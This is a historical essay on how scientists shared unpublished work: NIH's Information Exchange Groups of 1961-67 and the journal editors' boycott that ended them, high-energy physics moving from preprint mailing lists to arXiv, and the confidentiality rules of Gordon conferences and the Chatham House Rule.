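Psychologists could see from Garvey and Griffith's list which papers were forthcoming, but they still had to write to each author for a copy. In biology, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, removed that step. From February 1961 to February 1967, it copied unpublished papers and mailed them free to every scientist who had joined a group for the specialty. *Informal Communication Among Scientists* (Heenan and Weeks, 1971) evaluated the trial for the US Air Force. The trial was then largely forgotten until *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) reconstructed its history, partly from the letters of scientists whom NIH had invited to join.

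### How the groups worked

Errett Albritton, a seventy-year-old NIH administrator, and the biochemists David Green and Philip Handler thought of the scheme in January 1961. They called each mailing list an Information Exchange Group and each item a memo. A member sent a memo to NIH, whose printing office photographed the pages and mailed a copy to everyone else in the group. Nobody reviewed, edited or summarised the memos. The cover described the exchange as a "continuing international congress, by mail".

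Every new member received five conditions:

1. Only scientists actively working in the research area may belong.
2. The group exists to speed up science by speeding up communication between scientists in that area.
3. Members may send anything, including finished papers, drafts, unpublished findings and comments on other people's work.
4. Members have an obligation to send material as well as receive it, but each decides what to send and when.
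5. Members must treat a finding in a memo as a personal communication from a colleague and give credit for it if a question of priority arises. This also covers anyone to whom they show the memo.

The fifth condition addressed the fear of losing credit, which in David's theory is the main reason for withholding results. Albritton argued that a paper sent through a group was better protected than one sent straight to a journal, presumably because so many possible rivals had already received a copy.

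Each group had a chairman, usually a leading scientist in the area, who drew up the first list of members and decided on every later nomination or application. This gave the chairman a formal power over membership that nobody had in Price's colleges. NIH paid for the exchange and observed it. The original plan was for "leading investigators", but NIH soon opened membership to anyone above the level of graduate student, and Heenan and Weeks thought it was not difficult to get in.

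Some of the best-connected scientists did not want to join. Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, had spent six years exchanging informal papers in a private circle called the RNA Tie Club. But he turned Albritton down in 1961, writing that there was "far too much careless and rapid communication already" in his field. (Heenan and Weeks wrote that no scientist was known to have declined membership, but they had not seen this letter.) Sydney Brenner replied in 1963 that existing informal contacts were enough, which was probably true for him because he shared a laboratory with Crick.

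### Growth and cost

The first group started with 32 members and had 224 by the end of its third year. The number of memos rose from 14 in the first year to 143 in the third. Green described the scheme in *Science* in January 1964, and six more groups followed. James Watson and Marshall Nirenberg launched the last and largest, on nucleic acids and the genetic code, early in 1966. By then Crick had changed his mind and supported the scheme. He proposed members for the new group and sent it his "wobble hypothesis", which explains how a cell's machinery reads the genetic code.

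| Group | Subject | Members, February 1967 | Members outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electron transfer and oxidative phosphorylation (how cells produce usable energy) | 735 | 46% |
| 2 | Haemostasis (how bleeding stops) | 127 | 57% |
| 3 | Computer simulation of biological systems | 171 | 19% |
| 4 | Molecular basis of muscle contraction | 297 | 41% |
| 5 | Immunopathology (disease involving the immune system) | 611 | 45% |
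| 6 | Interferon (a protein that helps cells resist viruses) | 250 | 42% |
| 7 | Nucleic acids and the genetic code | 1,472 | 39% |

In all, the groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos. England and Japan had the most members after the United States. The Soviet Union had 101, Nigeria four and Senegal two. Green said that the memos kept scientists abroad, including those in communist countries, as well informed as their North American colleagues.

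In March 1965 Albritton estimated that each copy of a memo cost about 10 cents. By December, with 1,800 members, he estimated 48 cents a copy and $88.98 a year for each member, or about $160,000 a year in total. Since every member received every memo, a group that doubled both its members and its memos needed four times as many copies. NIH expected to spend more than $400,000 in the year to December 1966, although the cost of a copy had fallen to 41 cents. At that price, sending one memo to all of group 7 cost about $600.

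### What the members sent

Green had imagined members sending papers along with requests, protests and comments on each other's memos. But about 90 per cent of the memos in his own group were preprints of papers that later appeared in journals. According to Cobb, about 80 per cent of the memos across all seven groups were articles, and a journal had already accepted about a third of those articles. Heenan and Weeks concluded that Green's idea had never really been tried, because NIH had ended up running a preprint service.

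The members' choices fit David's theory fairly well. Cheats are hard to catch among several hundred strangers, so under the theory members would send such a group only work that is nearly safe to reveal. A complete paper that carries the author's name, and that every recipient has promised to credit, is much safer to share than a half-worked idea. But members may have sent finished papers simply because they already had them. A record of what the same people told close colleagues in private would help to separate the two explanations, but nobody kept one.

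Many members sent nothing. Heenan and Weeks remarked that for half of the memberships, joining the list was the scientist's only real participation. NIH could not enforce the fourth condition because each member decided what to send.

Derek Price and Donald Beaver used the first group to study who worked with whom. In *Collaboration in an Invisible College* (1966), they examined nearly 600 scientists and found a small core of very active researchers, surrounded by a large number of people who collaborated with them briefly. The most prolific author was also the one who collaborated most, and three of the next four were close to the top on both counts. (The paper became a chapter of the enlarged *Little Science, Big Science*. As Garfield (2005) pointed out in a message headed with the paper's full reference, the book's acknowledgements failed to mention that Beaver was its co-author.)

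This core looks much like the eight high producers Crane later found among the rural sociologists. The whole group was several times larger than the hundred or so people Price thought personal relationships could hold together, so it was probably an invisible college plus an audience. But joint authorship doesn't show who changed an experiment after reading a stranger's memo, and a professor who is named on every paper from a big laboratory will appear both prolific and collaborative whether or not collaboration helps.

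### Three surveys of the members

NIH wanted to know whether the memos had speeded up research, and it tried to find out by asking the people who received them.

In December 1964 Green, as chairman, wrote to 50 of the first members of group 1. Of the 43 who replied, 42 agreed that the exchange had made it easier to keep up with the literature, 36 thought it had sped up progress in the field, and 35 could think of a memo that had saved them time.

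The second survey went to all 150 members of the interferon group in August 1965, and 120 replied. About half said the memos brought them information six to twelve months earlier than their previous sources had, and another 40 per cent said three to six months. Only a third thought the exchange had "greatly" increased the rate of progress, while nearly two-thirds said "somewhat". When asked how it had helped, 57 per cent said it had suggested new leads sooner and 48 per cent said it had prevented unnecessary duplication. Only 12 per cent mentioned the chance to get comments on a manuscript before publication.

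Heenan and Weeks gave little weight to either survey, because the wording of the questions revealed the answer NIH hoped for. Green had also picked leading scientists, who were not a random sample even of his own group. They had known him and his project from the start and were replying to the man who ran it.

The third and largest survey went to all 3,663 members at almost the same time as the letter telling them that the service would close. Only 1,077, or 29.4 per cent, returned a usable form. Members who had found the memos useless had little reason to spend an hour on a questionnaire about a service that was ending, and some who had valued them may have been too discouraged to reply.

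The first question was which memos, identified by number, had influenced members' research decisions. NIH counted 483 people who answered it with some documentation. Of these, 456 described 1,021 instances in which a memo had helped. In 534 of those instances, they said, the memo had suggested new leads earlier, and in 342 it had prevented unnecessary duplication. Eight people described nine instances in which a memo had influenced a decision for the worse.

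Cobb reports that 94 per cent of respondents said a memo had influenced a decision for the better, but this counts the 456 as a share of only the 483 who answered this question. The 456 were 42 per cent of those who returned the form and 12 per cent of the membership. NIH thought the count was obviously far too low, since few people can remember the number of a memo they read two years ago. Heenan and Weeks agreed that it was unreasonable to ask for the number but saw no proof that the true figure was much higher. Their complaint that the question left no room for a negative answer is unfair, because the form's choices included "had no effect" and "was misleading". The 12 per cent is best read as a minimum for the share of members who believed that a memo had helped them, and it does not establish whether they were right.

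The second question asked how much earlier, on average, information had arrived by memo than in its final journal form.

| Average lead over the journal | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| More than 12 months | 5% |
| 6 to 12 months | 32% |
| 3 to 6 months | 31% |
| 1 to 3 months | 29% |
| None | 1% |
| 1 to 3 months later than the journal | 2% |

From these replies NIH calculated an average lead of five to six months. Its arithmetic was sound, since taking the middle of each band, and 15 months for the longest leads, gives 5.6 months. Heenan and Weeks rejected the figure because the bands are unequal and 60 per cent of the replies fall between one month and six. A few long leads do pull the average up, and the typical respondent gained a little under five months. The most common answer was six to twelve months in groups 1 to 6, but one to three months in group 7. This may be partly because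 NIH was sometimes taking up to two months to send out a memo, which was about as slow as *Science*.

A five-month lead over the journals is much shorter than the 9 to 16 months that Garvey and colleagues found for people who had heard a talk or report in the physical sciences they surveyed. The comparison is rough because fields differ, but it suggests that a member who relied on memos learned of work before journal readers did and after the author's friends.

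Members did not read most of what they received. On average, they estimated that they read 20 per cent of the memos completely and another 20 per cent in large part. They read only the abstract or summary of 32 per cent and only the title of the rest. The average for complete reading overstates what was typical, because nearly two-thirds of those who answered said they read no more than a tenth of the memos completely. Volume was not the only cause, since group 7 sent out about 15 memos a week and group 3 less than one, yet their members read about the same share. The interferon and haemostasis groups read the most, which NIH attributed to their members' similar interests.

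Members could also add their own comments. Heenan and Weeks sorted the 1,042 comments into 616 favourable and 426 unfavourable. Members most often praised the service's general usefulness, followed by its speed. Their most common complaint was that it circulated too little informal material, such as short notes. NIH described the response more favourably, writing that all 1,077 respondents had indicated that the service was of definite value to them, although only 666 had answered the question.

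All three surveys lacked a comparison group. Till reports in *Predecessors of preprint servers* (2001) that Albritton saw the seven groups as a pilot for 250 to 300 specialties that NIH might eventually support. With so many candidates, NIH could have chosen at random which specialties got a group first, then compared how long each field took to repeat or build on new results. As it was, Heenan and Weeks found the evidence that the groups had sped up discovery "at most fragmentary".

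### The editors' refusal

In January 1966 Albritton asked 39 members who were also editors or associate editors of leading journals whether the groups threatened the journals. Most said no, including John Edsall of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, who passed on the views of an international commission of biochemical editors.

Immunologists were the first to object. In April 1966 the American Association of Immunologists, which published *The Journal of Immunology*, voted 56 to 39 that group 5 should stop circulating papers. Its secretary, Sheldon Dray, set out nine objections in *Science* that August. The first was that a government agency should not circulate papers to a limited and selected group. The others included the lack of refereeing, copyright infringement, the cost, and the danger that memos would eventually replace the journals. The association also complained that authors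 were rushing papers into the exchange to establish priority. The biochemist Thomas Jukes answered the objections one by one, and wrote that the replacement of journals by memos would ordinarily be called "evolution".

Dray's first objection, that the service was unfair to outsiders, had some force. Taxpayers were financing a service that one scientist in each field could refuse to another, and libraries could not get the memos. But NIH kept the memos out of libraries partly so that it could call them personal communications and deny that it was competing with journals. The immunologists did not ask NIH to send the memos to everyone. Doing so would have resolved the complaint about selection but left NIH with no answer to the complaint about publication.

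*Nature*, itself a commercial journal, joined in that summer, attacking both the biology groups and a parallel proposal for physics. In August 1966 it criticized preprints for "inaccessibility, impermanence, illiteracy, uneven quality" and a lack of considered judgment, and suggested that NIH spend its money helping journals instead.

The decisive step came in Vienna on 10 and 11 September 1966, at a meeting of the same commission whose views Edsall had passed on in January. The editors of five leading journals, including his own, agreed to propose three rules to their editorial boards:

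1. The journals would refuse any paper that had already circulated through a group.
2. Authors could not submit a paper to a journal and a group at the same time.
3. Authors could not circulate a paper through a group after a journal had accepted it.

Groups 1 and 7, which had 60 per cent of all members, would normally have published in these journals. An author now had to choose between sending a memo and publishing in one of the best journals in the field. Since scientific credit comes with publication, hardly anyone would choose the memo. The editors meant to keep the plan private for the time being, but *Nature* reported it on 1 October under the headline "Preprints made outlaws".

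*Nature* then received seven letters in favour of the groups and one against, though the chairman of the haemostasis group had encouraged his members to write. On 11 November Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, asked in an editorial why anyone needed "government-subsidized shoddy" merchandise. A week later *Science* printed a letter from Eugene Confrey, a senior NIH official, announcing that the groups would take no new members after 15 November and no memos after 1 February 1967, and would close on 1 March.

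### Why NIH closed the groups

Confrey's two reasons were that the experiment had shown the idea was workable and that the groups had grown to the limit of what NIH's facilities could handle. He did not mention any fear that the groups threatened the journals, and wrote that a suitably controlled group could complement them. He advised anyone who tried again to keep a group as small as possible by choosing a narrow problem.

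In *Death of an Experiment* (1967), Green blamed the editors for the end of the groups. He wrote that they had acted without consulting the publications committee of his society, the American Society of Biological Chemists. He thought the reasons they gave, such as duplication and the lack of review, were a cover. In his view, they feared their journals would lose prestige if another body sent members the same papers six months to a year earlier. He rejected the charge that unreviewed memos must be poor, arguing that only a fool would send inferior work to 700 or more experts. He added that his group cost very little compared with what its members spent on research.

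Albert Henderson, the editor of *Publishing Research Quarterly*, thought that the service had simply failed. Henderson (2000), in *Medical journals are dead. Long live medical journals*, argued that NIH would hardly have dropped a popular free service while research funding was rising. If mainstream researchers had wanted it, he wrote, it would still exist. He also thought it had never threatened the journals, because authors compete for recognition and send anything worthwhile to an editor. As further evidence of failure, he said that the full report Confrey had promised never appeared and that librarians could not find it. NIH did produce an internal final report in November 1968, which Heenan and Weeks used, but did not publish it.

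Henderson has a point about the strain. Costs were more than doubling in a year, some members complained of too many memos, and at the 1966 average of about $57,000 a group, Albritton's 250 groups would have cost over $14 million a year. Confrey concluded that NIH must either expand the scheme to more fields or suspend it. But money doesn't explain why NIH closed the small groups along with the large ones. It could have cut costs by splitting group 7, or by mailing abstracts and sending full papers only on request. The editors' rules made these savings pointless in biochemistry, because members would have had little left to send. The timing also supports Green, since the announcement came about ten weeks after the meeting in Vienna. Most likely, rising costs had made NIH unwilling to defend the groups when the editors opposed them. Henderson's observation about authors explains why the editors'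 threat worked.

### Who had early access afterwards

The interferon group carried on without NIH after 93 per cent of its members voted to do so. According to Cobb, it circulated memos until at least the late 1970s, with help from the American Institute of Biological Sciences. To save money, it limited each memo to eight pages and printed them at reduced size. The British virologist David Tyrrell kept his copies, and Wellcome Collection's *Interferon Information Exchange Group* (1966) catalogues memos running to 1972. In the last weeks of the NIH service, members were still sending what look like full research papers. Wellcome Collection's *Information Exchange Group* (1967) lists one from 16 January 1967 on how interferon affects cells infected with vaccinia virus. The interferon group was small, its subject was narrow, and its members had always read an unusually large share of the memos,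 so its survival supports Confrey's advice. Its survival is also evidence against Henderson's claim that only the organisers wanted the service.

The roughly 3,400 members of the other six groups lost their memos. Nobody counted the drafts that scientists mailed privately before 1961 or after 1967, but indirect evidence suggests that early access went back to depending on personal contacts. Crick's circle and Brenner's informal contacts did not depend on NIH, and the Vienna rules applied to papers sent through the groups, so an author could still mail a draft to twenty friends. Simon Pasternack, an editor who opposed the physics proposal, suggested that journals refuse papers once 75 to 100 preprints had gone out. Such a rule would have let authors send preprints to an invisible college of about the size Price described, but not to the rest of the field.

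Well-connected scientists therefore probably lost little, and most of the loss fell on members without such connections. Michael Woodruff, a professor at Edinburgh, told *Nature* that the immunopathology memos had been of "enormous value" to him, though someone in his position could presumably have written to people instead. A young biochemist in Lagos or Warsaw would have found it harder to get onto a private list.

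In 1967 *Nature* announced that it would soon be publishing papers within a few weeks, with the aim of beating the groups "at their own game". This may have helped journal readers who had never belonged to a group, since faster publication lets everybody read new work sooner, including graduate students, whom the groups had excluded.

Biology had to wait a long time, however, for the open sharing of drafts. Till lists three obstacles that remained after 1967: the journals' ban, the loss of NIH's money, and many senior scientists' opposition to unrefereed papers. In 1969 the *New England Journal of Medicine* announced that it would not take articles that had appeared elsewhere, even in publications with a restricted circulation. In 1999 Harold Varmus, the head of NIH, proposed a public electronic archive of preprints. Individual scientists who replied were overwhelmingly in favour, but publishers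 and scientific societies lobbied so hard against the plan that it was dropped within four months. Two new services, PeerJ Preprints and bioRxiv, began circulating biologists' drafts in 2013 and did not meet the same hostility.

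## How high-energy physics moved from private mailing lists to arXiv

High-energy physics is the study of the smallest particles of matter and the forces between them. In the 1950s, its researchers mailed copies of their papers to people they had picked. They now post their papers on arXiv, a free server that opened in August 1991, and anyone with an internet connection can usually read a paper within a few days of its submission. The change took more than thirty years. Librarians did most of the early work, and two theorists who were swapping papers by e-mail completed it.

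### Who got the copies

Freeman Dyson, a young theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked its staff to run off 100 copies of a paper on Feynman diagrams to hand out at a meeting in New York in January 1949. The diagrams were a new way of organising calculations with drawings. Robert Oppenheimer, the institute's director, sent other copies to colleagues. Roth (2025), in *Formalizing Informal Communication*, takes the story from David Kaiser's history of the diagrams. Theorists soon kept personal mailing lists, and physicists who weren't on them read about the work months later in a journal.

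By 1970 high-energy physicists were producing about 3,000 preprints a year, twice as many as five years earlier. The author or his research group decided who received a copy, and their laboratory paid for it. Rosenfeld, Wakerling and colleagues worked at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley and the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), and described how this system worked there in *Preprints in Particles and Fields* (1970). Most Berkeley groups had mailing lists of several hundred names, and SLAC's theorists at one point had a list of 900. Well-known physicists at large institutions received piles of papers that didn't interest them, while researchers at small ones were often left off the lists.

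Mailing lists could favor well-known physicists without anyone intending it, because an author had more to gain from a famous reader than from an unknown one, and a group could list only people it had heard of. According to the Einstein Foundation's *Individual Award 2021*, a profile of arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, prominent professors got photocopies first and passed them to friends, whose students saw them next. Distance made access more unequal, since copies for the other side of the Atlantic went by surface mail to save money.

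Luisella Goldschmidt-Clermont, a librarian at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, described in *Communication Patterns in High-Energy Physics* (1965) a laboratory library that collected preprints and displayed them for its staff. They could see a paper about ten days after the author mailed it, and the journal arrived a median of seven months after the preprint. In that time, she noted, a team could plan an expensive experiment, set it up and get it well under way without knowing that another team had already finished a similar one. Journals for short letters took only five or six weeks. But more than two years later, two out of three letters on elementary particles still had no full paper, so a reader who relied on letters might never see the details.

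Goldschmidt-Clermont wrote that the mailing lists tended to create a "privileged class". A preprint library gave everyone in the building the same access, but most small laboratories and university departments could not afford one. She suggested a shared service and wondered who would start it, since the big laboratories had the means but felt little need.

### The argument over a central exchange

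Michael Moravcsik, a theorist at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's Livermore site, similarly complained in Physics Today (1965) that preprints mainly benefited already well-established people. He first proposed a registry, in which a clerk would list the title and author of every preprint and airmail the list to subscribers. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the big American laboratories, became interested in a bolder plan for a Physics Information Exchange that would send out the papers themselves.

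Moravcsik set out the plan in *Physics Information Exchange* in June 1966. A theorist anywhere in the world would send one good copy of a paper to a central office. Within about a week, the office would duplicate it and mail a copy to each of some 300 preprint libraries, where local researchers would share it. Members would pay nothing, and nobody would referee the papers. The papers would still count as private communications, so authors could publish them in journals as before. Since the commission already had the machines and clerks, it could try the scheme for six to twelve months and stop without losing an investment.

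Simon Pasternack, editor of *The Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, argued in *Criticism of the Proposed Physics Information Exchange* that a paper available to every interested physicist was already published, however it was labelled. Journals did not take papers that had appeared elsewhere, and he saw no reason to exempt these. He thought referees did most good by correcting errors and obscure passages before anyone else had to struggle with them, and that they would stop taking the trouble if everybody had already read the preprint. He also doubted that the exchange would save money, because authors who sent papers to preprint libraries had so far kept their personal mailing lists as well.

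The two men also disagreed about scale. Pasternack estimated that theorists published about 100 papers a month. He multiplied that by two to ten to include rejected papers, reports and comments, and expected five to ten times as many libraries as Moravcsik did. Sending 100 papers to 300 libraries would require 30,000 copies a month. Pasternack's multipliers would raise that to between 300,000 and 3 million.

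Moravcsik, in *Some Comments On Pasternack's Criticism*, answered that there were only 1,000 to 1,500 high-energy theorists in the world, and that all the theory mailing lists in Berkeley and Livermore combined had some 250 addresses. He soon proved right about libraries, as Rosenfeld and colleagues knew of about 150 in the Americas, Japan, Australia and New Zealand by 1970. Pasternack's lowest estimate of the number of papers was more accurate, since 3,000 preprints a year is 250 a month, though that figure includes experimental work. An exchange might also have encouraged people to write more, as Pasternack feared, but this was never tested because nobody ran one.

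Moravcsik thought that a publication had to be permanent and to have passed some scrutiny, so a preprint didn't qualify. This was the weakest part of his case, because he wanted preprints to reach everyone who needed them and still be private enough for the journals. NIH would soon find that biology editors would not accept both. He was more persuasive on refereeing. He said that referees worked faster when they had already read the preprint, and quoted an editor who would reject more papers if an exchange existed, because rejection would no longer keep a good idea from being read.

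Pasternack's alternative, which met his own main objection, was a registry that would number each document and issue a weekly list. It was close to what Moravcsik had proposed a year earlier. The list would tell everybody that a paper existed but let the author decide who received it, so an editor could hardly call the listing publication.

The full exchange never started. Physics Today's *A Debate on Preprint Exchange* records that the commission agreed to run it, then withdrew its support pending further thought. A *Nature* editorial complained about the "clubbiness" of private preprint networks, as Till notes, but also hoped that the scheme to widen them would be "stillborn". The American Institute of Physics studied the question and recommended in August 1967 that a trial begin with weekly announcements and add copies of papers later. It estimated the cost at about $360,000 for eighteen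 months.

### A weekly list of titles

CERN already had such a list. Goldschmidt-Clermont had proposed it in January 1961, and Roth found her memoranda in the laboratory's archives. The library would print the author, title and abstract of each preprint it received, and readers would write to the author for a copy. She wanted all high-energy physicists to have the privilege that only the few on mailing lists had. The library would accept papers in any language if they had an English abstract, and would not judge their quality. Physicists told her that a dated public record would also help settle who had been first.

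It always excluded plasma physics and chemistry, and for borderline topics Goldschmidt-Clermont considered how many CERN staff were interested. A physicist elsewhere with an unusual problem therefore depended on the interests of CERN's staff.

In January 1969 SLAC's library began mailing its own list, *Preprints in Particles and Fields*, throughout the Americas and to Japan, Australia and New Zealand. The American Physical Society's particle physics division sponsored it, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for it. Any preprint that reached the library by five o'clock on Wednesday appeared on Friday's list. Rosenfeld and colleagues had estimated the cost at no more than $15,000 for eighteen months. It came to about $8 a year per subscriber, less than a tenth of NIH's estimate per biologist in its groups.

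The list was cheap because most physicists wanted very few of the papers. SLAC's library had found that the average user read two or three from a weekly list of 50 to 75, and that 70 to 80 per cent of the preprints it announced received no requests. An exchange that mailed every paper to every library would have spent most of its money on copies that nobody opened.

In April 1969, SLAC asked the 1,600 or so recipients of its preprint list whether they wanted to keep receiving it. Of the 1,031 who replied, only 29 said no. The list was free then, but hundreds later paid for a subscription, according to SLAC's timeline of its library. The library also won over hostile editors with a section called "Anti-preprints", which gave the journal reference for each paper once it came out. Editors could use it to replace references to preprints with journal citations.

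Physicists far from the main laboratories now learned of new papers within days or weeks, but they often complained to SLAC that the papers themselves arrived very late or not at all. Meanwhile, the big laboratories were cutting costs by sending only one or two copies to each institution. Wilson (1969), in *International High-Energy Physics Preprint Network Emphasizes Institutional Exchange*, hoped that authors at Berkeley would limit personal mailings to 25 or fewer, sent to people they knew would read them. These mailings would still have let authors reach their closest colleagues first.

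In 1974 SLAC and DESY, a laboratory in Hamburg, turned their records into a computer database called SPIRES-HEP. Physicists who left SLAC in the early 1980s asked to keep their computer accounts so they could keep searching it. From the mid-1980s anyone on a suitable network could query it by e-mail, and it eventually had almost 5,000 registered users outside SLAC, in 44 countries. Searches returned only references. Sending whole papers electronically became practical after 1979, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth released TeX, a program that represents equations in plain text. By the late 1980s most of the field was using TeX.

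### Cohn's e-mails and Ginsparg's server

In the autumn of 1989 Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, missed a conference on string theory, a speculative branch of particle theory. She asked Ginsparg for some of the papers, and he e-mailed her the TeX files. She told Physics Today (2021) that she passed them on because she thought other people would like them too. Someone replied asking for a recent paper by Edward Witten, a leader of the field, so she walked down the hall and got it from him.

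Cohn was soon running an exchange for a couple of hundred people. When someone asked her for papers, she sent them and asked for theirs in return. Authors were keen to take part because they wanted people like Witten, who worked down the hall from her, to read their work. This helped physicists in other countries and at less prestigious universities, who got papers months before printed copies would have reached them. But the list was still limited to people she or her colleagues knew, and it depended on one postdoc's spare time.

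At a conference in Aspen in the summer of 1991, Ginsparg asked Cohn whether she had thought of automating her mailing list. She told him to go ahead, and he had some scripts ready a day or so later. In August he opened the server at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Cohn told her subscribers to switch to it. Authors e-mailed their TeX files to the server, which stored them, sent out a list of new titles and e-mailed any paper on request. For the first time, physicists could get a paper as easily as its title, without asking the author.

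David's theory of repeated exchange would predict trouble here. Cohn could stop sending papers to somebody who never contributed, but Ginsparg's server was open to everyone, so nobody could punish a reader for not contributing. Authors posted anyway, most likely because a dated paper on a server the whole field read was a claim to credit. Physicists were already willing to settle priority by the date a paper circulated, so holding back a finished paper would only have let somebody else post first.

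### How fast physicists took it up, and what it changed

Lattice theorists, a small and computer-minded group who simulate particles numerically, were among the first to post papers electronically. In 1992 they had already reached half their 2004 posting rate, according to Symmetry's *The growth of e-printing*. In *First steps toward electronic research communication*, Ginsparg counted 3,600 regular users of the original string theory section by 1994, and more than 20,000 users of the whole system in over 60 countries. By that September, more than 65 per cent of the 187 preprints SLAC catalogued each week were electronic.

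Information Today, a trade magazine for librarians, reports that papers in *Physical Review D* were citing preprints on the server within months of its start. *Citation analysis of LANL High-Energy Physics E-Prints through Science Citation Index (1991-2002)* found that more than 60 to 70 per cent of citations to the preprints came immediately after posting. This figure exaggerates how soon interest faded, because authors tend to cite the journal version of a paper once it appears. But it does show that physicists were referring to work, and perhaps building on it, before journals had printed it.

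Papers on arXiv were equally accessible but did not receive equal attention. arXiv lists each day's papers in order of arrival, and Haque and Ginsparg reported in 2009 that papers at the top of the list were cited more. In the theory section, the median paper in first place received 50 per cent more citations than the median paper further down. Part of the gap arose because some authors submitted just after the daily deadline to get the top spot, perhaps with their best work. But papers that came first by accident still had a 38 per cent advantage, which suggests that readers were not judging purely on merit.

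Pasternack had feared that journals would take on a secondary role, and he was partly right. Ginsparg wrote in 1994 that his colleagues had long regarded refereed journals as irrelevant to ongoing research. But physicists kept publishing in them. Till reports that 70 per cent of the papers on the server later appeared in journals and another 20 per cent in conference proceedings, and Stanford News reported in 2000 that physicists were submitting to print journals as often as ever.

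Peter Lepage, a physicist at Cornell University, said in Physics Today's *Ginsparg Takes Electronic Preprint Archive to Cornell* (2001) that the archive had "democratized physics". This is clearly true of access to papers, but download and citation counts can't establish whether physicists at poorer institutions produced better work as a result.

### Who may post, and what nobody posts

Anyone can read arXiv, but a new author needs an endorsement before posting. For many years an e-mail address at a recognised university was often enough. Since January 2026, a newcomer with such an address must also have been an author of an earlier arXiv paper in the same area, or else get a personal endorsement from an established author. The change hardly affects a student whose supervisor posts regularly, but a self-taught researcher has to persuade a stranger to endorse them.

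Moderators and sorting software then check each submission. Roth cites a study by Luis Reyes-Galindo, who found that acceptance can depend heavily on an author's access to institutional resources and on how closely the work follows mainstream research. Authors with little contact with a field, or with a slightly unorthodox topic, are more likely to have a paper rejected or moved to another category. Some of these papers are bad, so the pattern doesn't prove that moderators are unfair. The pattern resembles the older problem at CERN, where a paper's place on the list depended on whether the local staff cared about its subject.

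arXiv has also tightened its rules on what people may post. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It was receiving too many, a good number of them written with AI. Since February 2026 every paper must be in English or come with a full English translation, a stricter rule than Goldschmidt-Clermont's in 1961. Each of these measures saves moderators' time, and most of the cost falls on people with few contacts or little money.

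Much of what physicists know never appears in a preprint. Kaiser found that many of the first people to use Feynman diagrams had learned directly from Feynman, and that postdoctoral researchers carried the skill between institutes. Reading about the diagrams was no substitute for practising with someone who could already use them. Collins found the same thing with lasers, and the diagrams show that tacit knowledge matters even in work done with pencil and paper.

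Goldschmidt-Clermont saw a related problem among the people who built accelerators and detectors. They recorded their work in internal reports, full of jargon and printed in a few tens of copies, because they earned their reputations by making instruments that worked and had no time to polish papers. She thought urging them to publish would be useless and suggested giving them editors. A public server does little to solve this problem, because it distributes only papers that have already been written.

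Particle physicists also relied on conversation for their newest ideas. Sharon Traweek, an anthropologist who studied them in the 1980s, observed that they skimmed preprints mainly to find out whom to talk to, and treated the papers as a record of who had done what. Her account predates arXiv, so the server did not make these conversations private. Their privacy may be one reason physicists gave up control of their finished papers so easily.

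### Why physics succeeded where biology failed

The fields still differ greatly in how much they use preprints. In 2019, Garisto wrote for the American Physical Society that 1 or 2 per cent of the articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, had first appeared as preprints. *To Preprint or Not to Preprint* (2024), a survey of researchers who had published in 2021 and early 2022, found preprints much more common in physics, astronomy, mathematics and computer science than elsewhere.

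High-energy theorists and members of the NIH groups differed in how much of each other's work they needed. Size explains little, since the largest NIH group had about as many members as there were high-energy theorists in the world. Ginsparg thought it crucial that in his field the authors, readers and referees were nearly all the same people, who could judge a paper without an editor's help.

Habit probably mattered more. Particle physicists had been mailing preprints in bulk for years before anyone proposed a central service, so each new step made an existing practice cheaper. Some biologists had private circles too, but others had long distrusted preprints. Roth notes that zoologists at a 1948 Royal Society conference condemned them because the naming of species depends on the date of publication. Till adds that physicists had few patents to worry about, whereas a biologist who reveals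 a result early may lose one.

The journals made the most immediate difference. Unlike the biochemistry editors who turned against the NIH groups, the society that published *The Physical Review* also sponsored the preprint list and had to answer to members who wanted it. Its choice was also easier because the list carried only titles. If the Physics Information Exchange had gone ahead in 1966, Pasternack might well have turned against it, as the biochemistry editors did with the NIH groups.

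Biology had tried distributing whole papers, but physics put off doing so for 25 years, until it cost almost nothing and the editors had grown used to preprints.

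## Scientific meetings held off the record

Scientists in many fields hold closed meetings where speakers describe work that is not yet ready even for a preprint to people who have agreed to limit what they repeat. At the Gordon Research Conferences, a series of small meetings that began in the United States in 1931, nobody may publish what they hear without the speaker's consent. Under the Chatham House Rule, which a London institute for international affairs devised in 1927, participants may pass on what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

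### The Gordon rule

In the late 1920s the chemistry department at Johns Hopkins University began holding occasional summer meetings on new findings. The University of Pennsylvania Libraries credit Neil E. Gordon, who held the chair of chemical education at Johns Hopkins, with making them annual in 1931. In 1934 he moved them to Gibson Island, Maryland, because he wanted a more remote site. Frontiers of Science's *A Distinctive Operating Formula*, a history of the meetings, describes a timetable dating from the 1940s, with talks and discussion in the mornings and evenings, and afternoons left free for sport and conversation.

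Gordon's organisation had announced its off-the-record policy by 1937. It publishes no proceedings, though it encourages scientists to publish their own work elsewhere. Gordon Research Conferences' current *Policies* defines anything in a talk, poster or discussion as a "private communication" from the person who presents it. Anyone who wants to quote or publish it needs that person's written approval first. Nobody may record a talk or photograph a slide, and the restrictions extend to blogs and social media. The organisation also asks authors not to mention the conference in their papers. Everyone accepts these terms when they register.

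Speakers have some incentive to bring new work because attendees rate how close the material was to the cutting edge, and a committee uses these ratings when it reviews each conference.

### The Chatham House Rule

The Royal Institute of International Affairs, usually called Chatham House after its building, refined its rule in October 1992 and, according to Wikipedia's *Chatham House Rule*, again in 2002. Under the wording in Chatham House (2001), participants could use the information they received, but they could not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else present, or mention that they had heard it at a meeting of the institute. The current text omits the second restriction. The institute can also hold a meeting entirely off the record for speakers who need more protection.

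For its annual conference, the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024) reproduced guidance that prohibits organisers from circulating the list of participants to anyone who did not attend. According to the guidance, people speak more freely when they need not worry about being quoted publicly, and can express views that their employers may not share.

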